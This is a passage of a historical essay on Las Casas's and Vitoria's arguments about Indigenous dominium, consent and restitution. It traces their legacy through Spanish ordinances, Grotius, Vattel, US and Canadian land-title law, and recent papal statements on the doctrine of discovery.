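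In the divided city, then, the four hundred would win, and six hundred Christian households would stay under a prince they no longer want. Vitoria could fairly object that a single stubborn household should not have the power to block everyone else. The rule is easier to defend if it covers only the surrender of independence. The city could then still remove a prince who governed against the common good, as Las Casas thought any free people might, and it could replace him with one of its own citizens.

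### What the pope could give

If just rule comes only from the people, Alexander VI had no Indigenous kingdoms to give away. Yet Las Casas never denied that the pope's grant was valid. He treated it as a commission to convert the inhabitants. In his *Thirty Very Juridical Propositions*, which he wrote to defend his rules for confessors, he claimed that the pope could divide the task of converting unbelieving kingdoms among Christian princes, to avoid confusion. In Las Casas's account, the pope did so for the good of the unbelievers, and the princes received "a most perilous duty and office" for which they would answer to God.

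In his twelfth reply to Sepúlveda, translated by Glanville and colleagues, Las Casas disputed the claim that Pope Alexander VI had wanted the Spaniards to conquer first and preach afterwards. He pointed out that Alexander had described the inhabitants as peaceful and asked for teachers. He argued that the monarchs had understood this, because they instructed Columbus on his second voyage to treat the inhabitants lovingly, give them presents and punish any Spaniard who harmed them. In her will, Isabella had called conversion the chief purpose of the grant and asked her heirs to protect the inhabitants' persons and property.

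This is good evidence that the monarchs professed a mission of peace, but Las Casas quoted selectively. In this reply he left out the bull's clause making the monarchs lords with full jurisdiction. Isabella's will mentions lands "both conquered and remaining to be conquered", so she expected the conquest to continue. His reading is more convincing as an account of what a pope could lawfully have granted than of what Alexander and Isabella intended.

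Las Casas held that the commission also obliged the monarchs to pay for preaching and good government in the Americas, out of their Spanish revenues if necessary, and that the treasure they were receiving strengthened this duty. The *Principios* also require them to put the good of these peoples before their own interests.

Las Casas borrowed from Church law on elections to explain how a commission could become rule. Méndez Alonzo explains that a man elected to an office gained a claim to it that took precedence over other people's claims, but he could not exercise its powers until he was confirmed. In the same way, Las Casas argued, the pope's grant gave Castile a claim to supreme rule over the Americas, but only the free acceptance of the inhabitants could turn that claim into rule.

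### What changed after 1551

For some years Las Casas treated baptism as the moment when Indigenous peoples accepted Castilian rule. In the nineteenth of his *Thirty Propositions*, he wrote that all Indigenous rulers and communities must recognise the monarchs of Castile as their sovereigns once they had freely received the faith, and that no judge could punish them for refusing before then. He did not say what would happen if they became Christians and still refused.

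Surviving manuscripts of Las Casas's twelfth reply to Sepúlveda, written before the judges met again in April 1551, have the same gap. In it he said that Christians had only a right to preach to unbelievers, but a much stronger right to preserve the faith of people who had already accepted it. He argued that the pope had given a Catholic monarch supreme jurisdiction over the Americas for this purpose, without taking away the native rulers' jurisdiction.

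Las Casas filled the gap in the version he printed in September 1552. He now wrote that converts who refuse to accept the king sin, but that nobody may make war on them for it while they keep the faith and act justly. The king's lordship exists for their good, he argued, so a war to impose it would defeat its purpose. Lordship that served the ruler's own interests would be tyranny. He added that people should understand his nineteenth proposition only in this sense. Glanville and colleagues cite the historian Vidal Abril-Castelló, who called the revision an "ideological and tactical revolution".

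The word fits if one compares the two versions of the reply. But if Las Casas wrote the *Principios* in about 1545, he already believed that all just rule came from the people, and in 1552 he applied this belief to Castile's own claim. The revision also did not give converts a full right to refuse, because he still called refusal a sin. Like someone who wrongly turns down good advice, they could not rightly be forced, but they were not free in conscience to choose as they liked.

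Las Casas went further near the end of his life in *De thesauris* ("On the Treasures"), a treatise about the gold and silver that Spaniards were digging out of Peruvian tombs. *The Legal Foundations of Las Casas's Warnings on the Destruction of Spain* (Cárdenas Bunsen, 2017) dates the treatise to 1563. In it he set out the comparison with Church elections and the requirement that everyone consent. By this standard, Spain had not yet acquired the right to exercise its rule in Peru, three decades after conquering it.

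### What the conquerors owed

People who never lost their dominium still own what conquerors have taken from them. Las Casas drew this conclusion in the 1540s in his *Confesionario*, a set of rules for priests hearing the confessions of conquerors, encomienda holders and others who had profited from the conquest. Before confessing, a dying conqueror had to sign a notarized document giving the priest power over his whole estate, so that the priest could return it to the people the conqueror had robbed or to their heirs. His children could inherit none of the plunder. A man who held slaves had to free them and pay them for their work. Priests were to deny absolution to anyone who refused.

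Las Casas could not enforce these rules in any court, so in his *Confesionario* he relied on the one sanction priests controlled. Sepúlveda called the work a libel. Las Casas answered that six Dominican theologians had approved it, including Cano and Carranza, two of the Valladolid judges.

In his twelfth reply, Las Casas said that every war of conquest so far had been unjust, and that everyone who had taken part owed full restitution, as far as they could pay. He extended the debt to Sepúlveda, reasoning that anyone who excused the conquerors discouraged them from repenting and so kept their victims from being repaid. Moral theologians held people liable for theft they had encouraged. But the Crown had refused to license Sepúlveda's book, and most of the plundering took place before he wrote it. At most, Sepúlveda owed what victims would have recovered if he had kept quiet, an amount nobody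 could have calculated.

Las Casas was more careful about the monarchs. He said that the conquerors had acted against royal orders, and that any order which seemed to permit war had been obtained by deceit. He added, as a purely hypothetical case, that if the monarchs had authorised such wars, they too would be guilty of mortal sin and would owe restitution *in solidum*, which makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole debt. If ten raiders split a thousand stolen ducats equally and nine disappear, the tenth owes the full thousand. But the Requirement was a royal document that threatened war, so by Las Casas's own premises the Crown owed a very large debt.

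Vitoria's rule about conscience gave the conquerors a possible defence, since a man who follows the advice of the wise is not to blame if they turn out to be wrong. This could excuse a soldier from guilt, but it could not make him an owner. Someone who buys a stolen horse in good faith has not sinned, but he still has to return it when its owner appears. Good faith would matter more for the harm done in the conquest, such as the killings, which Las Casas thought nobody could ever repair.

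Restitution was also practical enough for confessors to demand it. Maldavsky (2019) reports that people in the Andes practiced it in an adapted form, probably because Dominicans were so influential in Peru. In the *Twelve Doubts*, which Cárdenas Bunsen dates to 1564, Las Casas argued that the king of Spain also had to restore the government of Peru to the heir of its Inca rulers. Public dominium had survived the conquest too, and returning private goods did not restore it.

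Las Casas thought the people the Spaniards had attacked could go on fighting them until the Spaniards made amends. In 1549 Indigenous people in Florida had killed the Dominican missionary Luis de Cáncer, and Sepúlveda used the case to argue that preachers needed soldiers. Las Casas replied that four Spanish fleets had already ravaged that coast, and that the inhabitants could not tell a friar from the men who had put him ashore. They had a right to be at war with the Spanish, he wrote, "from now until Judgment Day". In the manuscript, his reason was that nobody was compensating them for the harm.

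### Who speaks for a people under a tyrant?

A theory that protects peoples can end up protecting whoever rules them. A cruel king who turns the Spaniards away may be refusing help that his subjects would welcome, and one who invites them in may be handing over subjects who would rather resist.

Las Casas's principles answer part of this. A king who governs for his own benefit is a tyrant, so he cannot consent on his people's behalf. But that does not allow the Spaniards to consent for them instead. If a guardian steals from an orphan, the orphan needs an honest guardian, but a stranger who exposes the theft does not acquire the estate. Likewise, the tyrant's people are entitled to choose a native successor, a foreign king or a different form of government.

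Rule by consent requires finding out what the people want. Neither Las Casas nor Vitoria described how to hold a vote, or who could count it fairly with a Spanish army nearby. But under Las Casas's presumption of freedom, anyone who claims to rule by consent must show that he has it, so doubtful cases go against him. Silence or cheering out of fear is not enough to show consent.

The same presumption counts against some of the rulers he defended. The Incas had conquered many of the peoples they governed, and the Mexica had taken tribute from towns they had defeated. If rule is just only when the people have chosen it, these subject peoples could object to their rulers on the same grounds as the Incas could object to Spain. In the *Principios* Las Casas relied on Indigenous rulers having held their jurisdiction since time immemorial, rather than on election, but the Incas' conquests were not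 that old. Restoring the Inca would have returned Peru to a native ruler, but some of his former subjects might well have refused their consent.

A town that had suffered under Mexico could therefore freely accept Charles V as its own ruler, but this would give him no right to a neighbouring town that had not suffered, so the Spanish claim still fails.

### Supreme lordship over people who may refuse

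Sepúlveda thought Las Casas had undone his own case by conceding that Castile was the supreme lord of the Americas. He reasoned that if the Crown had a true title, it could enforce that title. Las Casas insisted to the end of his replies that he was not undermining the title but wanted to put it on a lawful basis.

The comparison with an elected official removes much of the conflict between the papal grant and the need for consent. Castile's title held against other Christian princes from the day of the grant, but it would hold against Indigenous peoples only once they accepted it. Las Casas expected them to accept gladly if the Spaniards treated them well, and he gave the example of Verapaz, in Guatemala, which he and other Dominicans had entered without soldiers. He told Sepúlveda that God could wait if a people took ten years longer to convert.

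These peoples would still have lost their independence if they had accepted. As Méndez Alonzo describes it, Las Casas planned a federation of Christian kingdoms in which native princes kept their lands and governed their subjects under the emperor. But in his January 1553 treatise on Castile's title, Las Casas wrote that after baptism all the native rulers' jurisdiction would derive from the kings of Castile. A prince who holds his power from someone else has less public dominium than he had before. Las Casas thought this change would do the prince very little harm, but in his mature view a prince who disagreed was entitled to refuse without being attacked for it.

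Baptism raises a harder problem. Unbelievers were outside the Church's authority and could refuse both the faith and the king. Converts could still refuse the king, though doing so was a sin, but the Church could compel them to keep the faith. They were safe from war only as long as they kept it and acted justly, and Spaniards would have judged whether they did. An Indigenous people that wanted to be sure of governing itself therefore had a good reason to remain unbaptised, a strange result for Las Casas, who had spent much of his life trying to convert them.

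## What did the arguments change in law and practice?

The Crown of Castile never accepted the conclusions Las Casas drew from Indigenous dominium. It kept Mexico and Peru, and no Inca got his kingdom back. But it first tried to stop the arguments and later rewrote the rules for new expeditions in response to them.

### The order, the missing verdict and the unprinted book

Charles V's order of November 1539 against discussing the Indies at San Esteban had a modest effect. Vitoria gave no further public lecture on the conquest. His students first printed his lectures on it at Lyon in 1557, eleven years after his death, according to Tyler (1980), in *Concerning the Indians lately discovered*. But Charles had sent the order only to that convent, and theologians soon took up the subject elsewhere. Carranza lectured on it in 1540 and Cano in 1546.

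Vitoria did not expect kings to listen. *Defending Empire* quotes a letter in which he wrote that they think "from hand to foot", their councillors even more so, and that it was foolish for a man like him to talk about government. Pagden finds this disingenuous, because the Crown often relied on theologians like him. Soto went to the Council of Trent as a Spanish delegate, and Cano advised Philip II in his quarrel with Pope Paul IV. The Crown valued their advice on other matters, so doubts about their competence can't explain why it ignored them on the Americas.

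Charles had wanted to know how he could bring the peoples of the Americas under his rule with a clear conscience. The Valladolid judges never published a verdict, and he received no ruling that he had to obey or openly reject. The halt to conquests he ordered in 1550 did not last, and by 1565 Spaniards were founding settlements in Florida and the Philippines.

The refusal to license *Democrates secundus* had a clearer result. It kept the dialogue out of print until 1892, so Sepúlveda's fullest argument did not reach most readers, while Las Casas's version of the debate circulated. The refusal did not mean that the Crown had sided with Las Casas, because the Crown let the encomienda continue. The Crown may also have had its own motive, since a book that called encomiendas a just reward for conquerors would have helped the settlers whose power the Crown was trying to limit.

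### "Pacification"

In July 1573 Philip II issued new ordinances for discoveries and settlements. They banned the word "conquest" for expeditions and replaced it with "pacification", because the king wanted his subjects to proceed in peace and charity and did not want the old word to give them a pretext for force. Settlers were to win friendship through trade and gifts. They were also to stay out of wars between Indigenous peoples, which ruled out the kind of alliance that Vitoria had accepted as a title to conquered land.

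The ordinances also told settlers what to do if the inhabitants did not want a Spanish town:

1. The settlers should explain that they had come as friends, to teach the inhabitants about God and an orderly way of life, and did not intend to take their property.
2. They should repeat this several times, with the help of friars and interpreters.
3. If the inhabitants still objected, the settlers should build the town anyway. They should take nothing that belonged to individual inhabitants, and do no more harm than their own safety required.

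This was a great improvement on the Requirement, and it resembles the early steps of Vitoria's argument about travellers. But Philip's ordinances protected private dominium far better than public dominium. A people that cannot stop foreigners from founding a town on its land, under a foreign king, has lost much of its self-rule even if every family keeps its field. Las Casas had wanted those families to be able to refuse such a town.

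The Crown did not change the basis of its claim either. It went on relying on the papal donation, which Vitoria had rejected outright as a title in 1539. *Defending Empire* reports that the donation remained the monarchy's principal title until its American kingdoms collapsed in the nineteenth century. The 1680 law code for the Indies based the king's lordship on the donation "and other just and legitimate titles", which it did not list.

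### What happened on the ground

The ordinances did not end wars of conquest or forced labour. In the 1570s the viceroy of Peru, Francisco de Toledo, forced more than a million Andean people to move into new towns and drafted thousands of men a year to work in the silver mines of Potosí. In 1572 he executed Túpac Amaru, the last independent Inca ruler. In 1599 soldiers under Juan de Oñate attacked the pueblo of Acoma, in what is now New Mexico, after its people had killed about a dozen Spaniards. The soldiers killed hundreds of the inhabitants, and Oñate condemned many of the survivors to years of servitude. In 1608 Philip III made it lawful to enslave Mapuche people captured in the war in Chile.

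Some evidence also suggests that practice improved. In northern Mexico, Spanish officials ended a war of about forty years against the Chichimeca peoples around 1590, largely by giving them food, clothing and tools. The change can't be credited to the theologians alone, since fighting had cost a great deal and achieved little. A Spanish court also convicted Oñate of cruelty in 1614. The conviction came late and did nothing to free Acoma, but it shows that the rules could be used against a governor.

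The most lasting gain was probably in the courts. From the 1590s a special tribunal in Mexico City heard Indigenous people's cases cheaply, and communities across Spanish America sued settlers over land and sometimes won. These suits made sense only if Indigenous people could own land, as Vitoria had argued and the Crown's own lawyers had long conceded. But the king's judges decided them under the king's law, so every successful suit also confirmed his jurisdiction.

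At a session in Madrid on 23 November 2026 to mark five centuries since Vitoria took his chair, the rector of Salamanca, Juan Manuel Corchado, told King Felipe VI that "Salamanca dared to ask, and the Crown knew how to listen". The university printed the speech in *El rector resalta la trascendencia histórica de Francisco de Vitoria* (2026). Corchado also said, rightly, that few empires had ever stopped to ask whether they were just. But Charles tried to silence the friars who raised that question, and his successors listened mainly when doing so did not mean losing the empire.

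### Grotius and Vattel

Spain's rivals had better reasons to quote Vitoria than Spain did. Hugo Grotius, a Dutch jurist who wrote in defence of the Dutch East India Company, cited him in *The Free Sea* (1609) to argue that the Portuguese had no right to the East Indies by discovery or papal gift. This argument supported both Asian rulers' defence against Portugal's claims and Dutch access to their ports.

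In *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), Grotius held that nobody can claim by discovery what other people already possess, even if the owners are wicked, hold false beliefs about God, or are slow-witted. He also rejected war against supposed natural slaves. He argued that nobody has a right to force something on a person because it would be good for him. This is Vitoria's distinction between capacity and title, without the claim that Aristotle had agreed with it.

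Grotius gave less protection than Vitoria in two other ways. He thought that a people wholly without reason, if one existed, would own nothing and could claim only the necessities of life, as charity. Vitoria had held that even the permanently insane have rights and, it seems, dominium. Grotius also thought that kings could punish grave crimes against nature, such as cannibalism, outside their own territory, and he named Vitoria among the writers he disagreed with. This revived an argument for war that Vitoria and Las Casas had both opposed.

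Grotius's account of property also had consequences for Indigenous land. In a passage that Tyler reprints, Grotius starts, as Vitoria did, from a time when people held everything in common. He compares what each person then took for his own needs to a seat in a public theatre, which belongs to whoever has sat down in it. Grotius thought that some American peoples still lived in this way. The comparison implies that others may not push a people off land it is using, but it does not settle how much unused land a people may keep.

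In *The Law of Nations* (1758), Emer de Vattel called the conquest of Mexico and Peru "a notorious usurpation" and criticised Grotius for arguing that kings could punish other nations. But he also held that every nation has a duty to cultivate the earth. He thought peoples who roamed over more land than they needed could not complain if Europeans who were short of land settled on part of it. He still praised the Puritans of New England for buying the land they settled.

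Under Vattel's test, a people could lose land for hunting over too wide an area instead of for reasoning too badly, but Europeans would still judge whether it had met the standard. The facts did not support this argument either. Tyler points out that most of the peoples south of the present Canadian border practised some form of agriculture, and that there were no blocks of unoccupied territory for settlers to take.

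### Discovery in an American court

In 1773 and 1775 the Illinois and Piankeshaw peoples sold large tracts of land to private buyers. William M'Intosh later bought land in the same region from the United States government. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court had to decide whose title was good. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned as follows:

1. To avoid fighting one another, the European nations had agreed that discovery gave title to the discovering government against all other Europeans.
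2. So only that government could acquire the land from its inhabitants.
3. The inhabitants remained rightful occupants and could go on using the land. But they no longer had complete sovereignty, and they could sell only to the discoverer.
4. Britain's right had passed to the United States.
5. So American courts could not uphold the private purchases, and M'Intosh won.

Marshall did not claim that this was just. In the passage that Tyler quotes, he wrote that the character and religion of the inhabitants had "afforded an apology" for Europe's claim to superiority, and that the rulers of the old world had "found no difficulty in convincing themselves" that civilisation and Christianity were ample compensation for independence. He called the claim extravagant, but thought a judge could not overturn it once a whole country's property depended on it. He wrote, "Conquest gives a title which the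 Courts of the conqueror cannot deny". Joseph Story, who sat on the Court with him, said in 1833 that the Europeans had "employed little reasoning" to support a principle that suited their ambition.

Vitoria had also used discovery to keep other Christians out, but never against the inhabitants. Marshall's third step does take something from them. He treated an agreement among European buyers as a defect in the Illinois' title, although the Illinois had not been party to it. If three merchants agree that only one of them will bid for a farmer's horse, the farmer still owns the horse outright and may sell it to a fourth.

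Making the government the only lawful buyer of a Native nation's land lowered the price the nation could get. Suppose a nation owns 10,000 acres that settlers would buy at $1.25 an acre, the price the United States charged for public land from 1820. On an open market the nation could get about $12,500. As the only lawful buyer, the government can offer ten cents an acre, pay $1,000, and resell the land for $12,500. The nation may refuse, but refusing gets harder as settlers move onto the land and the government does not remove them.

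In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Marshall wrote that the tribes' relation to the United States resembled "that of a ward to his guardian". Together with the earlier ruling, this made the United States both the tribes' guardian and the only permitted buyer of their land. By contrast, Inés's uncle, as her guardian, may not buy her vineyard for himself, because he would be setting the price on both sides.

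Marshall moderated his position a year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*. He wrote that discovery could not affect the rights of those already in possession, and that the laws of Georgia had no force in Cherokee territory. He cited Vattel for the rule that a weak state doesn't lose its self-government by accepting a stronger one's protection. The ruling did the Cherokee little good, since in 1838 the United States army drove most of them west.

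### Cohen's claim for Vitoria

The lawyer Felix Cohen, who had worked on Indian policy at the US Interior Department, argued in *The Spanish Origin of Indian Rights in the Law of the United States* (1942) that American respect for tribal land and self-government came largely from Spain, and above all from Vitoria's teaching that Indigenous peoples were true owners. In his account, Vitoria's principles entered the law of nations, and American statesmen and judges took them from there when they bought land by treaty instead of seizing it.

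A modest version of the claim is plausible. Tyler similarly holds that the law of nations influenced how European states dealt with Indigenous peoples, and that Spain, which arrived a century before its rivals, set many precedents they followed. Grotius had read Vitoria closely, and Marshall had read Vattel. But there are several good reasons not to give Vitoria as much credit as Cohen did.

Marshall did not cite Vitoria in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*. He worked mostly from English charters and colonial history, including the commission that let John Cabot claim lands unknown to Christian peoples. English settlers also had practical reasons to buy land, since buying was usually cheaper than fighting and a signed deed helped them in disputes with other colonists. The English had little respect for Spanish legal claims. *Defending Empire* quotes the astronomer John Dee, who said that the papal bulls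 "importeth not a Portingale fig".

A bigger problem is that American law let discovery limit Indigenous ownership, which it should not have done if Vitoria's influence had decided the matter. The law most resembles his lecture in its guardianship, which he had neither affirmed nor entirely condemned. Robert Williams, one of the critics who thought that the Salamanca theologians took back what they had granted, sees Vitoria as a source of the legal language that justified conquest. Cohen and Williams may both be partly right, because the lecture contains material for either tradition.

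Cohen also wanted courts and officials to honour tribal rights, and it helped to show that those rights were older than the United States. This does not make him wrong, but it explains why he stressed Vitoria's account of ownership more than the grounds for Spanish rule that Vitoria accepted. Earlier admirers had been just as selective. Samuel Johnson said in 1763 that he loved the University of Salamanca for declaring the conquest unlawful, but Pagden replies that the university never went that far. The English jurist Travers Twiss praised Vitoria and Soto in 1856 for defending the oppressed, and later took a salary to defend Leopold II's occupation of the Congo.

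### What the popes have taken back

According to the law firm Mandell Pinder, the term "doctrine of discovery" comes from the 1823 decision. In recent decades Indigenous leaders have asked the Catholic Church to renounce the doctrine, because papal grants such as *Inter caetera* contained an early version of it. In the *Joint Statement on the "Doctrine of Discovery"* of 30 March 2023, two Vatican departments repudiated "those concepts that fail to recognize the inherent human rights of indigenous peoples", including this doctrine. According to the National Catholic Register, they also said that the doctrine had never been Catholic teaching and that the old papal documents had been tied to political questions.

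This defence is fair as theology, because a grant of territory is not an article of faith, but it doesn't answer the complaint, which was about what the grants had done. The Vatican also gave no evidence that anyone had formally rescinded the bulls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Responding to Indigenous demands, Vatican repudiates the 'Doctrine of Discovery'* (2023).

The Vatican relied instead on *Sublimis Deus*, the 1537 bull in which Paul III defended Indigenous liberty and property. Canada's bishops cited it too, according to *Vatican Repudiates 'Doctrine of Discovery,' Used as Justification for Colonization*. The bull is weaker evidence than they suggest, because it did not settle whether Indigenous peoples could rule themselves, and Alexander's grant had claimed rule over them for Castile. In 1538, under pressure from Charles V, Paul also annulled the letter that threatened enslavers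 with excommunication, which left the principle in place without the penalty that would have made settlers take notice of it.

In his first encyclical, published on 25 May 2026, Leo XIV asked pardon for the Church's part in slavery. *Pope Leo XIV makes historic apology for Vatican's role in legitimizing slavery* (Winfield and Santalucia, 2026) reports that no earlier pope had publicly acknowledged that popes gave European sovereigns authority to subjugate and enslave unbelievers. Leo wrote that the Holy See had intervened "to regulate and legitimize forms of subjugation" at the request of sovereigns. This concedes more than the 2023 statement because it treats the bulls as acts of the papacy, not only as documents that others misused.

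Two weeks later Leo praised the School of Salamanca before the Spanish parliament. *Viaggio Apostolico in Spagna* (Leo XIV, 2026), the official text, records his remark that the chamber contains images of Isabella and Ferdinand, the monarchs who had received Alexander's grant. He credited the Salamanca masters with seeing that nobody could use reason to make force or self-interest look legitimate. He admitted, NPR reported, that society and the Church "did not always live up to these insights". He didn't mention that some of the masters had also given reasons for Spain to stay in the Americas.

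The centenary has mostly celebrated Vitoria as the founder of international law. The Universidad de Salamanca's *El Palacio de las Naciones de Ginebra acoge un homenaje* (2026) announced a session in the council chamber named after Vitoria at the United Nations in Geneva. The League of Nations built the chamber for its Council, which supervised the mandates. At the Madrid session, the philosopher María Martín Gómez credited John Mair with pushing Vitoria's generation to think afresh by asking why the discovery of new worlds should not lead to new ideas. Mair's own new ideas included the claim that the islanders of the Caribbean were slaves by nature.

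### What a recognised title is worth

Phil Fontaine, a former national chief of Canada's Assembly of First Nations, welcomed the Vatican's 2023 statement on the doctrine of discovery and said it was now up to governments to act. He singled out the United States, "where the doctrine is embedded in the law". The US Supreme Court cited the doctrine as recently as 2005, in a case about New York land that the Oneida people had bought back. In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), the Court ruled that the Constitution did not require the government to compensate a Tlingit group in Alaska for timber it had sold from their ancestral land, because Congress had never recognised their title as ownership. Vitoria held that taking an owner's goods without cause was theft, whether or not the taker recognised him as the owner.

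Canadian law now gives Indigenous owners more rights. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada declared for the first time that a First Nation held Aboriginal title to a specific territory. A nation with this title may decide how to use the land and keep the profits. But it can transfer the land only to the Crown, and the Crown may override the title for a sufficiently important public purpose if it respects its duties to the nation. The court also held that the Crown acquired an underlying title to all the land when it asserted sovereignty, and the court did not ask the Crown to justify this.

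Canadian courts have not settled how Aboriginal title affects private property. In August 2025 a court in British Columbia ruled that the Cowichan Tribes hold Aboriginal title to an area of Crown, city and private land in Richmond, and that the Crown had infringed it without justification by granting private titles there. The Cowichan had not asked the court to cancel private owners' titles. Powless (2026) reports in *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case* that the area's largest landowner failed to get the trial reopened. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal in a New Brunswick case brought by the Wolastoqey nations. St.Pierre (2026) explains in *Supreme Court silence leaves questions lingering over Aboriginal title and private property* that this left open whether Aboriginal title can prevail over privately owned land. The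 court has since agreed to hear a First Nation's claim to part of Nootka Island, off Vancouver Island, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *Supreme Court of Canada to hear appeal* (2026).

These courts have also reversed the burden of proof, which Vitoria placed on the newcomers. In Canada, an Indigenous nation claiming title must prove that it occupied the land, and kept others out, when the Crown asserted sovereignty. The Cowichan trial lasted more than 500 days.
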